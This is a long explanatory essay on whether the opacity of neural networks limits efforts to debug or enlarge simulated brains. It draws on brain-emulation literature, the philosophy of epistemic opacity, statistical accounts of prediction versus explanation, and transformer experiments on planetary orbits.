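# Whether the opacity of neural networks limits our ability to enlarge or repair simulated brains

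## Simulated brains and the argument from opacity

A simulated brain is a computer model meant to reproduce the activity or behaviour of a brain or a large part of one. Neuroscientists have built such models for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, which each have 100,000 or more. They have also modelled regions of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons in all. The human brain has about 86 billion.

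*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions scientists who hope to learn how perception and memory arise from circuits of neurons, clinicians who would like to test treatments on a simulated brain before trying them on patients, and others who expect AI systems with a brain-like architecture to be easier to align with human values. Most of these uses require more than a model that runs, because its builders will eventually want to correct its mistakes, and some will want to make it bigger or more capable. The argument from opacity holds that they may be unable to do either, because even people who can inspect every part of a simulated brain may not be able to say how the parts produce what it does.

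### Artificial networks and living ones

The worry comes from experience with artificial neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. Such a network is a large mathematical function made of many small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

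y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" layers. Nautilus' *Is artificial intelligence permanently inscrutable* describes them as often showing no pattern that a person could interpret and no obvious connection to the input or the output.

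Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random. The network makes a prediction, and a program compares it with the right answer and computes an error, *E*. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

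where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a great many examples until the error stops falling. So the engineers write the layout of the network and the training rule, but what the finished network does depends on the weights, which are a very long list of numbers.

The units were inspired by neurons, but Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay introduction from October 2025, that machine-learning networks have very little in common with brain tissue. A typical artificial network has one kind of unit, weights that stay fixed once training ends, and little or no representation of time. A brain has many types of cell, and its neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, whose timing can matter. Its connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear, and hormones and other signalling chemicals alter how whole populations of cells respond.

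Some neurons behave in ways that a diagram of their connections would not suggest. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes collected cases in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). One is conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a food if nausea follows a few hours after eating it, but not if the nausea comes minutes or days later. The mechanism seems to lie in neurons of the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two molecular processes that run down after about three and eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input would be unable to make sense of the data.

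### Simulation and emulation

Researchers still describe how much of this biology a model copies using a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom drew in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They borrowed the term "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by imitating the other's low-level functions.

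They also gave a stricter version. Let a system have a state x(t), a rule *f* that turns the present state and the input *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently. If so, no model could satisfy the strict definition for long. They suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

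Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, from abstract information-processing modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts placed the necessary level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Whole brain emulation assumes that there is a scale below which a simple summary can replace the fine detail without changing what happens above. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if there is no such scale, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

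Zanichelli and colleagues adopted and sharpened this distinction in 2025. They define an emulation as a system that matches the original's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They contrast this with a large language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistics of the prose and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The language model can't do this because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the writer's brain.

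To make the boundary usable, Zanichelli and colleagues set out the minimum a model must include to count as an emulation, which they called a "minimal brain emulation". The table compares their criteria with the opposite end of their scale.

| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete wiring diagram with verified synapses |
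| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity (change in connections) | None | Full, including growth and pruning |
| Model of the single neuron | Not specified | Several compartments per neuron |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how neurons respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
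| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster |

A model that meets the criteria is only a candidate, and how faithful it is to the original is a separate, quantitative question. The criteria are still demanding, though their numerical thresholds are not settled. Schons, who worked on both documents, requires only millisecond time resolution in his lay guide and adds a virtual body to the list. No existing model scores highly on every dimension that Zanichelli and colleagues rated.

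Usage is even looser at the other end of the scale. Schons calls language models successful brain simulations in the guide, but his 2026 Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, does not call them that because they process information with a different architecture. The broader term "simulated brain" covers emulations and models that only match outputs, and the argument from opacity concerns both.

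### Two ways to build one

One way to build a simulated brain is to record a living one and train a network on the recordings. Andreas Tolias and his group did this for part of the mouse visual system. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), they showed eight mice clips from action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice see movement better than detail or colour, and recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity while cameras tracked the animals' eyes and behaviour. They trained a core model on the pooled data. With a little more training, they could turn it into a "digital twin" of any one mouse, which predicts how that mouse's neurons will respond to new videos.

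A group at a 2023 workshop on brain emulation wanted to take this much further. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* (2023) summarises their proposal, "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". They would first record a mouse's entire life on video and audio. Software would then infer the structure of a neural network that behaves as the mouse does, with help from a scan of the mouse's wiring. The approach is attractive because it aims for functional equivalence, which avoids the need to solve many open problems in neuroscience.

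The other way starts from anatomy. Researchers fix a brain, cut it into very thin slices, image them, and trace every neuron and synapse to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They then turn the map into a program. In 2024, for example, a group in Berkeley published a fruit fly model with more than 127,000 neurons. The researchers feed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. Each neuron that receives input computes its firing rate from the activity of the neurons that connect to it, the strength of those connections, and whether each one excites or inhibits. Activity spreads through the wiring until it reaches the neurons that control feeding, and the researchers compare the pattern with recordings from real flies.

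In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined a model of this type to a virtual fly body in a physics simulator. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than that headline and calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

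In practice the two methods overlap, because a connectome-based model can have both real wiring and trained parameters. Electron microscopy, the usual imaging method, shows where the synapses are but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Modellers have to assume those values or fit them to recordings of activity, and newer software lets them fit the values much as engineers train an artificial network.

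### Debugging and upscaling

Debugging software means removing its faults. For a simulated brain, it helps to divide this work into three steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, and fixing it without creating new faults.

Suppose a fly model feeds normally but never grooms. Researchers would notice the fault only if they knew that healthy flies groom and checked whether the model does. The cause might be a mistraced connection, a badly fitted synaptic strength, or a hormone that the modellers left out. A change that makes the model groom may disrupt feeding, because the same neurons can serve both. Faults can also come from the original brain, since a faithful copy of a diseased brain would reproduce the disease, and a clinician might want to repair that too.

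"Upscaling" is a slipperier word, because people use it for four different undertakings.

- Running faster. The model stays as it is and the computer speeds up. There is plenty of room for this at the human scale. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, and Asimov Press gives its speed as 1/120 of real time, so that five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.
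- Simulating a bigger animal. Here the modellers go from worm to fly to mouse to human, and each step needs new data about a new brain. The Fudan model had the neuron count of a human brain but not the wiring: the team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than the real number.
- Fitting a bigger network to more data. This is the ordinary route to progress in machine learning, where predictions tend to improve as the network and its training set grow.
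- Adding capacity to a finished simulated brain. Someone takes a working model of a particular brain and gives it more than the original had, for instance a larger cortex or a longer memory.

Only the last of these requires a brain that no animal has ever had, so there is no original to copy or to check the simulation against. In the argument from opacity, "enlargement" mainly refers to this case.

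### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from the work of several writers. Some of them disagree with one another, and at least one rejects a premise that the others supply.

1. A working simulated brain will be opaque to its builders.
2. An opaque network predicts what a brain will do without explaining how the brain does it.
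3. Repairing a simulated brain requires an explanation of how it works.
4. Enlarging a simulated brain requires such an explanation as well.
5. Interpretability research, which tries to recover the computations inside trained networks, will not remove the opacity in time.

These premises imply that nobody will be able to repair or enlarge a simulated brain reliably. An explanation here is an account of which parts and processes produce an outcome, good enough to predict what would happen if someone changed them. The premises about repair and enlargement are independent, so someone who thinks that repairing a simulated brain takes less insight than enlarging it could accept only the conclusion about enlargement.

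A model trained on recordings is an artificial neural network, so the claim that it will be opaque needs little extra support. For models built from a connectome, support comes from optimists about emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom presented it as an advantage that emulation has "little need for whole-system understanding". On their account, builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They could have all of that and run it successfully without any insight into how the parts produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation does require some functional understanding, because builders have to know which data matter and how to test the result. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, similarly argues that a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, so anyone able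 to emulate the cells can emulate the whole.

Byrnes imagines the source code of such an emulation as billions of lines specifying, for example, that neuron number 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron number 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. He holds that an opaque emulation like this could not be modified, but he does not believe that anyone will get one to work. He expects that successful emulation will require reverse-engineering the brain first, and that the result would be legible code, including parts with names like "value function", wrapped around large illegible tables of one person's memories and habits.

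As machine learning has spread through neuroscience, researchers have returned to the old theme of the gap between predicting and explaining. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) raises the question of whether completely mechanistic models will ever succeed for whole organisms, and contrasts them with black-box networks, whose predictive power is growing. The Transmitter's 2026 essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* says that scientists could not understand the brain and now cannot understand the model of it either. Scientific American has published a similar warning that computational neuroscience may produce more black boxes that perform tasks but remain inscrutable. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a stronger claim in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, arguing from case studies of motor cortex and vision that the understanding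 a model gives trades off against its predictive accuracy. Others disagree, including Crook and Kästner, who see no fundamental trade-off and think the fear of swapping one black box for another is unfounded.

Byrnes writes that until a simulation reproduces the behaviour of the original, its builders have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses during suckling, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew exactly what these cells did and could reach them unusually easily. It still took decades to produce a model in which the pulses arose from the properties of the individual cells, partly because the cells turned out to release oxytocin and other signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive input. Builders of an opaque emulation would face many such mismatches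 between the simulation and the original, often without knowing what the component was supposed to do.

The premise about enlargement also comes from a thought experiment by Byrnes. In it, someone has an uninterpretable file that perfectly simulates one very intelligent and kind adult. The owner could run many copies of the file at high speed but could do nothing else with it, since changing bits at random would mostly break it. If people understood how the emulation worked, they could train a new version with ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price. Byrnes worries about the dangers of powerful AI, so he would prefer the unreadable file because it can't be modified in these ways, but that same opacity is an obstacle for anyone who hopes to improve simulated brains.

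The remaining possibility is that researchers will learn to read the file in time, which means roughly before people want to repair or enlarge a simulated brain that is already running. The sources cited here give no common date for when that will be. Pessimism about interpretability is based on theoretical results as well as slow progress. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, cites proofs that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An intervention here means silencing some set of neurons to see what changes. Even the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ different sets.

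## What it means for a network to be opaque

The first premise of the argument is that a working simulated brain will be opaque to its builders. This claim is odd because the builders can read every number in the program. They can print all the weights of a trained network and recompute each step by hand for a given input. People still call such networks black boxes, and a little arithmetic shows why.

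Take a unit with inputs 0.5, 1 and 0.2, weights 0.8, −0.6 and 1.5, and a constant *b* of 0.1. Its function *f* turns negative sums into zero, so the output is

f(0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.1) = f(0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = f(0.2) = 0.2

If the middle input rises from 1 to 1.5, the sum falls to −0.1 and the unit outputs zero. A few such units together can still be easy to follow. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1, and that a network computes

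h₁ = f(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = f(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, and it is easy to explain why. The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The unit h₂ is positive only when both are on, and subtracting it twice cancels the count in that case. Someone who knows this can also predict that damage removing h₂ would make the network output 2 when both inputs are on.

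Suppose the network has a million weights. A person who took ten seconds over each multiplication would need almost four months, without sleep, to process one input. For a fly model with 50 million synapses, a single time step would take nearly sixteen years if every synapse carried a signal. The person would then have the right output and an enormous list of intermediate sums, but no short explanation like the one for h₁ and h₂.

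### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Most philosophers who write about opacity start from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person but not another, and can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it. It is *essentially* opaque to a person if the kind of creature they are makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. Whether a process is opaque also depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as an essential part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention.

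Humphreys was thinking mainly of computations with too many steps, performed too fast, for anyone to check. But he also borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg in which the main difficulty is interpreting the output, not checking it. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape". A reader would still have to work out where in the tape to find the water's temperature or turbulence, and more time would not help much without the right concepts.

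Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a computation's speed doesn't determine whether it is opaque. A simple calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. With a large enough program, checking every step could take longer than a lifetime. Someone who checked them all might still not know how the steps interact, or how much each one contributed to the result.

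Creel therefore distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Climate modellers can lose this when they patch a model with "kludges", local fixes that make it work but have no theoretical motivation.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists discovered errors in standard software when they ran the same calculation on two packages and compared the results.
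- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would never reveal it.

A person can have any one of these without the others. The opacity of a trained network is mostly functional. An engineer can trace how every unit responds to a new image, at least in a smaller network, but this doesn't show why the network classified the image correctly. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms. Engineers write the training algorithm and know how it works. Training then produces a second algorithm, which nobody wrote. A diagram of the parts helps explain ordinary software, but it does little to explain a trained network because the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous.

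It also matters who lacks the knowledge. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) calls opacity "shallow" if only the people affected by a system lack it, such as a customer whose bank could explain why it refused a loan but doesn't. Opacity is "standard" if the experts do not know either, and "deep" if they could not possibly find out. If a company sold access to a simulated brain but kept the code secret, the opacity would be shallow, and publishing the code would remove it. The argument about repair and enlargement requires at least standard opacity. It does not require deep opacity, because its only premise about interpretability research is that it will come too late.

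An opaque model can still work well. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can trust opaque machine-learning methods where other methods provide independent checks on the results. A simulated brain could likewise be both accurate and opaque. Whether its opacity would prevent people from understanding the brain is a further question.

### How a network learned and what it learned

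One distinction that Doboszewski and Elder survey is the philosopher Florian Boge's, between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it has learned. One of his examples comes from particle physics. Researchers trained a network to distinguish the traces of a hypothetical particle from background events. When they removed information about the particle's mass from the data, the network could still tell the two apart to some extent. When they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, it could only guess. So they learned what the network had relied on without looking at how its weights had changed during training.

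They could do this because they worked with simulated data and already knew which quantities might matter. Boge doubts that the same approach would work if a network detected something scientists had no concept for yet. This seems a serious difficulty for brain models. Neuroscientists can test whether a model of the visual system relies on movement or contrast, but they have no comparable list of candidates for much of the brain.

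The other half of the distinction, how networks learn, is the subject of a recent analysis by Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They start from the observation that engineers have complete access to the training process, including the learning rule, the data and the source code, and still cannot anticipate much of what will happen. For comparison they use a formula with which biologists model the size of a population from one generation to the next:

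xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

After ten steps, the formula gives 0.530 if it starts from 0.51 and 0.996 if it starts from 0.52. Anyone can carry out the steps, but it would be hard to guess the result without doing so.

Stein and Raidl find three sources of similar trouble in the training of networks.

Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random from a probability distribution. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of that distribution determined whether training succeeded. In another, the choice of distribution changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl concede that it is debatable whether these count as small changes with large effects, like those in the population formula.

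Another source of opacity is feedback between the weights. The size of each weight's next adjustment depends on the current values of all the other weights, and that adjustment then affects their later adjustments. This makes it hard to find a useful theory of how the weights of a realistic network will change, so researchers mostly run experiments and generalise from the results.

The last is sensitivity to the training data. In one case, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order in which a network receives its examples can also matter.

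Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because networks could not learn as they do without these features. They add that the search for ways to make networks less opaque, other than building readable ones from the start, might be a "pipe dream". Their evidence probably doesn't support this, because it concerns the course of training, and a person can understand a trained network without knowing how it was trained. For example, someone can fully understand the small network with h₁ and h₂ without knowing where its weights came from. Opacity about learning is a bigger problem for people who want to train a new or larger version of a network, because they can't predict how the training will go.

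In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording drew a similar line between what people can and may not be able to understand about a network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, training goal and learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects, and a person can understand all of them. After training, the network's knowledge of what many kinds of object look like is spread over millions of weights, which may be impossible to summarise briefly. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, so the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the resulting connections. They suggest that neuroscientists should concentrate on the rules.

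This ties understanding to brevity, although a short description can still be hard to understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends a close connection between understanding and compression, but it also discusses Nicod's axiom, a single formula that can replace the usual axioms of elementary logic but is much harder to reason with. So a short description of a network's weights might be as baffling as the weights themselves. Lillicrap and Kording can accept this, since their argument requires only that people cannot understand something if every account of it is too long to take in. More importantly, a repairer may not need an account of all the weights. Creel argues that partial transparency can be enough for a particular purpose, and someone who wants to fix one fault might need only an account of the part that causes it.

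### Whether a copied brain is opaque in the same way

Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys' idea of opacity to people, whose minds are often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves. If nobody knows how a brain produces a person's decisions, an exact copy of that brain will at first be no better understood. But perhaps nobody could make the copy without first learning how the brain works.

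Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a database of parts and local rules would be enough to simulate a brain. They distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, from knowledge of detail, which is knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. Suppose the brain combines an object's features into a single concept through synchronised oscillations, and that these arise from the properties of individual neurons. A correct simulation of the neurons will then produce the oscillations, even if the builders have never heard of them.

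How much builders need to understand about a brain to simulate it depends on the simulation's level of detail. A simulation of individual molecules would rest mostly on basic mechanics, which scientists understand well, but it would require immense computing power. A simulation made of whole brain regions would require far less, but its builders would have to know what each region computes. A more detailed simulation therefore requires less knowledge of what the brain is doing, and it may be more opaque to its builders as a result.

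Sandberg and Bostrom qualify the hypothesis by assuming that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Choosing the data and testing the result also take some functional understanding, so they expect that in practice builders will have a broad knowledge of low-level processes, though far too little to explain thought. They think a finished emulation would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, so it might not stay opaque.

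An example from Steven Byrnes illustrates the hypothesis. Suppose you have a program file called "factor.exe", which solves hard factorisation problems. You can run it straight away, but working out its algorithm from the machine code would be much harder. If brains are like this file, people could copy and run one without deciphering it.

A program file runs because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows the workings of neurons that well. Neurons do much more than take inputs at the dendrites and produce outputs at the axon, and some of what they do may be so subtle that nobody would think to measure it without a reason to look. The neurons behind conditioned taste aversion, which have molecular timers that run for hours, are the sort of case he has in mind. An idea of what a circuit is for can supply that reason. Byrnes therefore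 expects that builders will need knowledge of the brain's algorithms to make up for gaps in their knowledge of its parts. Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", has come to a similar view because the copy has to be validated.

If Byrnes is right, people who succeed in emulating a brain will already understand a good deal of it, so the premise that the emulation will be opaque to them is only partly true. Only the individual's memories and habits would remain opaque, much as Lillicrap and Kording's programmer understands the learning rule but not the weights. Byrnes's reasoning depends on the measurements being incomplete, so a scanning method that captured everything relevant about each cell, including things nobody had thought to look for, would weaken it. The reasoning also applies less well to trained brain models, because their builders can fit a network to recordings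 without knowing how a neuron works.

Even perfect knowledge of the local rules would not guarantee a transparent model. Astronomers use equations from established physics to simulate the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are still opaque, because the people who build and use them do not fully understand why they succeed or fail. Other models are easier to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes one by the economist Thomas Schelling, which gives squares of two colours on a chessboard a preference for neighbours of their own colour. Even mild preferences lead to a fully segregated board. The rules do not specify this result, but it is easy to understand once one has seen it, because the squares are so alike and the rule is so short.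 A brain has many types of cell and a wiring diagram that no short rule generates, so a simulated brain looks more like the plasma simulations, and is perhaps even more opaque.

### Trained and connectome-based models compared

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" sometimes for a computation and sometimes for the model that the computation serves. In simulated brains, one can be opaque when the other is not. A connectome-based model may involve a computation that nobody can follow, even though researchers know which neuron each of its units represents. The table applies the distinctions above to both types of model.

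| What people may want to know | Trained brain model | Connectome-based model |
|---|---|---|
| What each part stands for | Often nothing in particular, since hidden units need not match neurons | A particular neuron or synapse on the map |
| What happened in a given run | Available in full, if someone records it | Available in full, if someone records it |
| Which algorithm the whole follows | Mostly unknown, because training produced it | Mostly unknown outside well-studied circuits, because evolution and experience produced it |
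| How it came to be as it is | Engineers can repeat the training but often cannot anticipate its course | The map is a snapshot, with no record of the animal's development |
| What it has learned | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown, and inherited from the animal |

The last row conflicts with Boge's claim that opacity about what was learned has no counterpart in conventional simulations, because scientists build these from concepts they already have of the thing they are simulating. His claim holds for a climate model, but only partly for a connectome-based model. The equations for the neurons in such a model come from theory, but the wiring comes from an animal that had already learned things and whose ancestors had evolved. Anyone who copies the wiring copies the results of that learning without knowing what they are.

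Connectome-based models have a clear advantage in the first row. In the Berkeley fly model, for example, researchers can follow activity through identified neurons from taste to feeding, whereas a hidden unit in a network trained on mouse recordings may have no equivalent in the mouse. The advantage shrinks when modellers fit the missing properties of a connectome-based model to recordings. Each synapse in the model still corresponds to one in the connectome, but its fitted strength may be just a number that made the predictions accurate.

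## Prediction, explanation and understanding

The second premise of the argument is that an opaque network predicts what a brain will do without explaining how the brain does it. Some philosophers would once have denied that prediction is possible without explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim equated the two, arguing that to explain an event is to show, from general laws and the circumstances, that it was to be expected. By that standard, neuroscientists could claim to have explained a neuron if they had a network that predicted its every response. Few philosophers still accept Hempel's account, as Chirimuuta notes.

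### Two uses of a model

Statisticians have had a similar dispute. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. A statistician may want to predict the responses to future inputs, or to find out how nature connects inputs to responses. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians assumed a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation, and estimated its constants from data. The other 2% treated the inside as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well, such as a neural network.

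Breiman sided with the minority. In the 1970s he had worked on a US Environmental Protection Agency project to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of the compound's fragments. His decision tree, built from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum, was right 95% of the time. He also warned that when statisticians fit an assumed equation to data, their conclusions are about the equation's mechanism, which may differ from the one in nature. So a model that anyone can read may still give a false explanation.

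Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new observations. She shows why the two call for different choices with a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. Variance measures how much the fitted model would change with a different sample.

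Suppose, using invented numbers, that the noise is 4. A model with the correct causal form has no bias, but it must estimate many constants from little data, so its variance is 5 and its total error is 9. A cruder model that leaves out some real causes might have a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 7. The cruder model predicts better even though it is wrong about the causes.

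Shmueli still thinks prediction is useful to people who want explanations. If a black box predicts much better than the best theory, the theory is probably missing something in the data. A trained brain model can likewise show neuroscientists how much of a neuron's behaviour is predictable.

### Predictions that survive an intervention

Many researchers in statistics and machine learning now treat a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. An essay in The Transmitter illustrates this "invariant prediction" with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. L-DOPA can also cause headaches, so an algorithm could use headaches to predict which patients will get better, although the headaches do not cause the improvement.

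Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose a trial has 200 patients.

| Group (invented data) | Patients | Have headaches | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes L-DOPA | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Does not take L-DOPA | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose also that, within each group, headaches are equally common among patients who improve and patients who don't. Then 73 of the 100 patients with headaches improve, but only 17 of the 100 without. An algorithm given no information about the drug can predict that patients with headaches will improve and the rest will not, and it will be correct for 156 of the 200 patients, or 78%.

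Now the doctors give everyone a painkiller that stops the headaches and does nothing else. The algorithm predicts that nobody will improve, but 90 patients still do, so its accuracy falls to 55%. A rule that predicts improvement from L-DOPA is right about 170 patients, or 85%, with or without the painkiller.

Statisticians write "do" for a deliberate change, to distinguish it from something they merely observe:

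P(improves | no headache) = 17%
P(improves | do(no headache)) = 45%

If headaches were the only cause of improvement, the two numbers would be equal. The gap between them is the algorithm's error, and no amount of data from the original trial would reveal it, because nobody in that trial took a painkiller.

The essay adds that a rule must still hold under an intervention to provide a causal explanation, but this alone does not reveal a mechanism. The rule about L-DOPA still holds under the painkiller intervention, yet someone could know the rule without knowing that dopamine is involved. To find that out, researchers have to measure and change the steps between the drug and the symptoms. For example, they could stop the brain from turning L-DOPA into dopamine and see whether patients still improve.

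A trained brain model can make the same mistake as the headache algorithm. Suppose two neurons in a mouse are active together because both receive signals from a third, which the experimenters did not record. A network trained on the recordings may learn to predict the second neuron's activity from the first's. Its predictions will be good until someone silences the first neuron. The network will then predict that the second stops firing too, but in the mouse it will keep firing.

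### A network trained on planetary orbits

It is hard to check whether a brain model has found the true mechanism, because nobody knows what it is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this problem by studying planetary motion, where the mechanism is known. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star according to Newton's laws. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones.

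The network's predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the network would make use of Newton's law of gravity when it had a new task. The law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r:

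F = G·m₁m₂/r²

They trained the network a little further to output forces instead of positions, using a small number of correct examples. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's predictions. Five different samples gave five different laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

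In a similar test, networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello almost always chose legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but with the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such networks learn only as much about the board as their original task requires.

The experiment shows that near-perfect predictions are weak evidence that a network relies on the law behind the data. It does not show what the network computes instead, or that transformers cannot learn Newton's law. The strange formulas are the best short descriptions a search program could find of some of the network's bad answers, and the network may not contain anything like them.

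In fact they can. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the first team's way of coding positions had held the network back. The first team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and so couldn't measure distances well enough to compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues, who include Andreas Tolias of the mouse digital twins, gave their network exact coordinates. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

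This number matters because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that sees just two positions therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, which is closer to the method of Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

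The networks did just this. When the network was given two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given a hundred, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse about equally well, but the force less accurately. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to errors in individual positions. The network that had learned the causal law therefore predicted less well, much as one would expect from Shmueli's formula.

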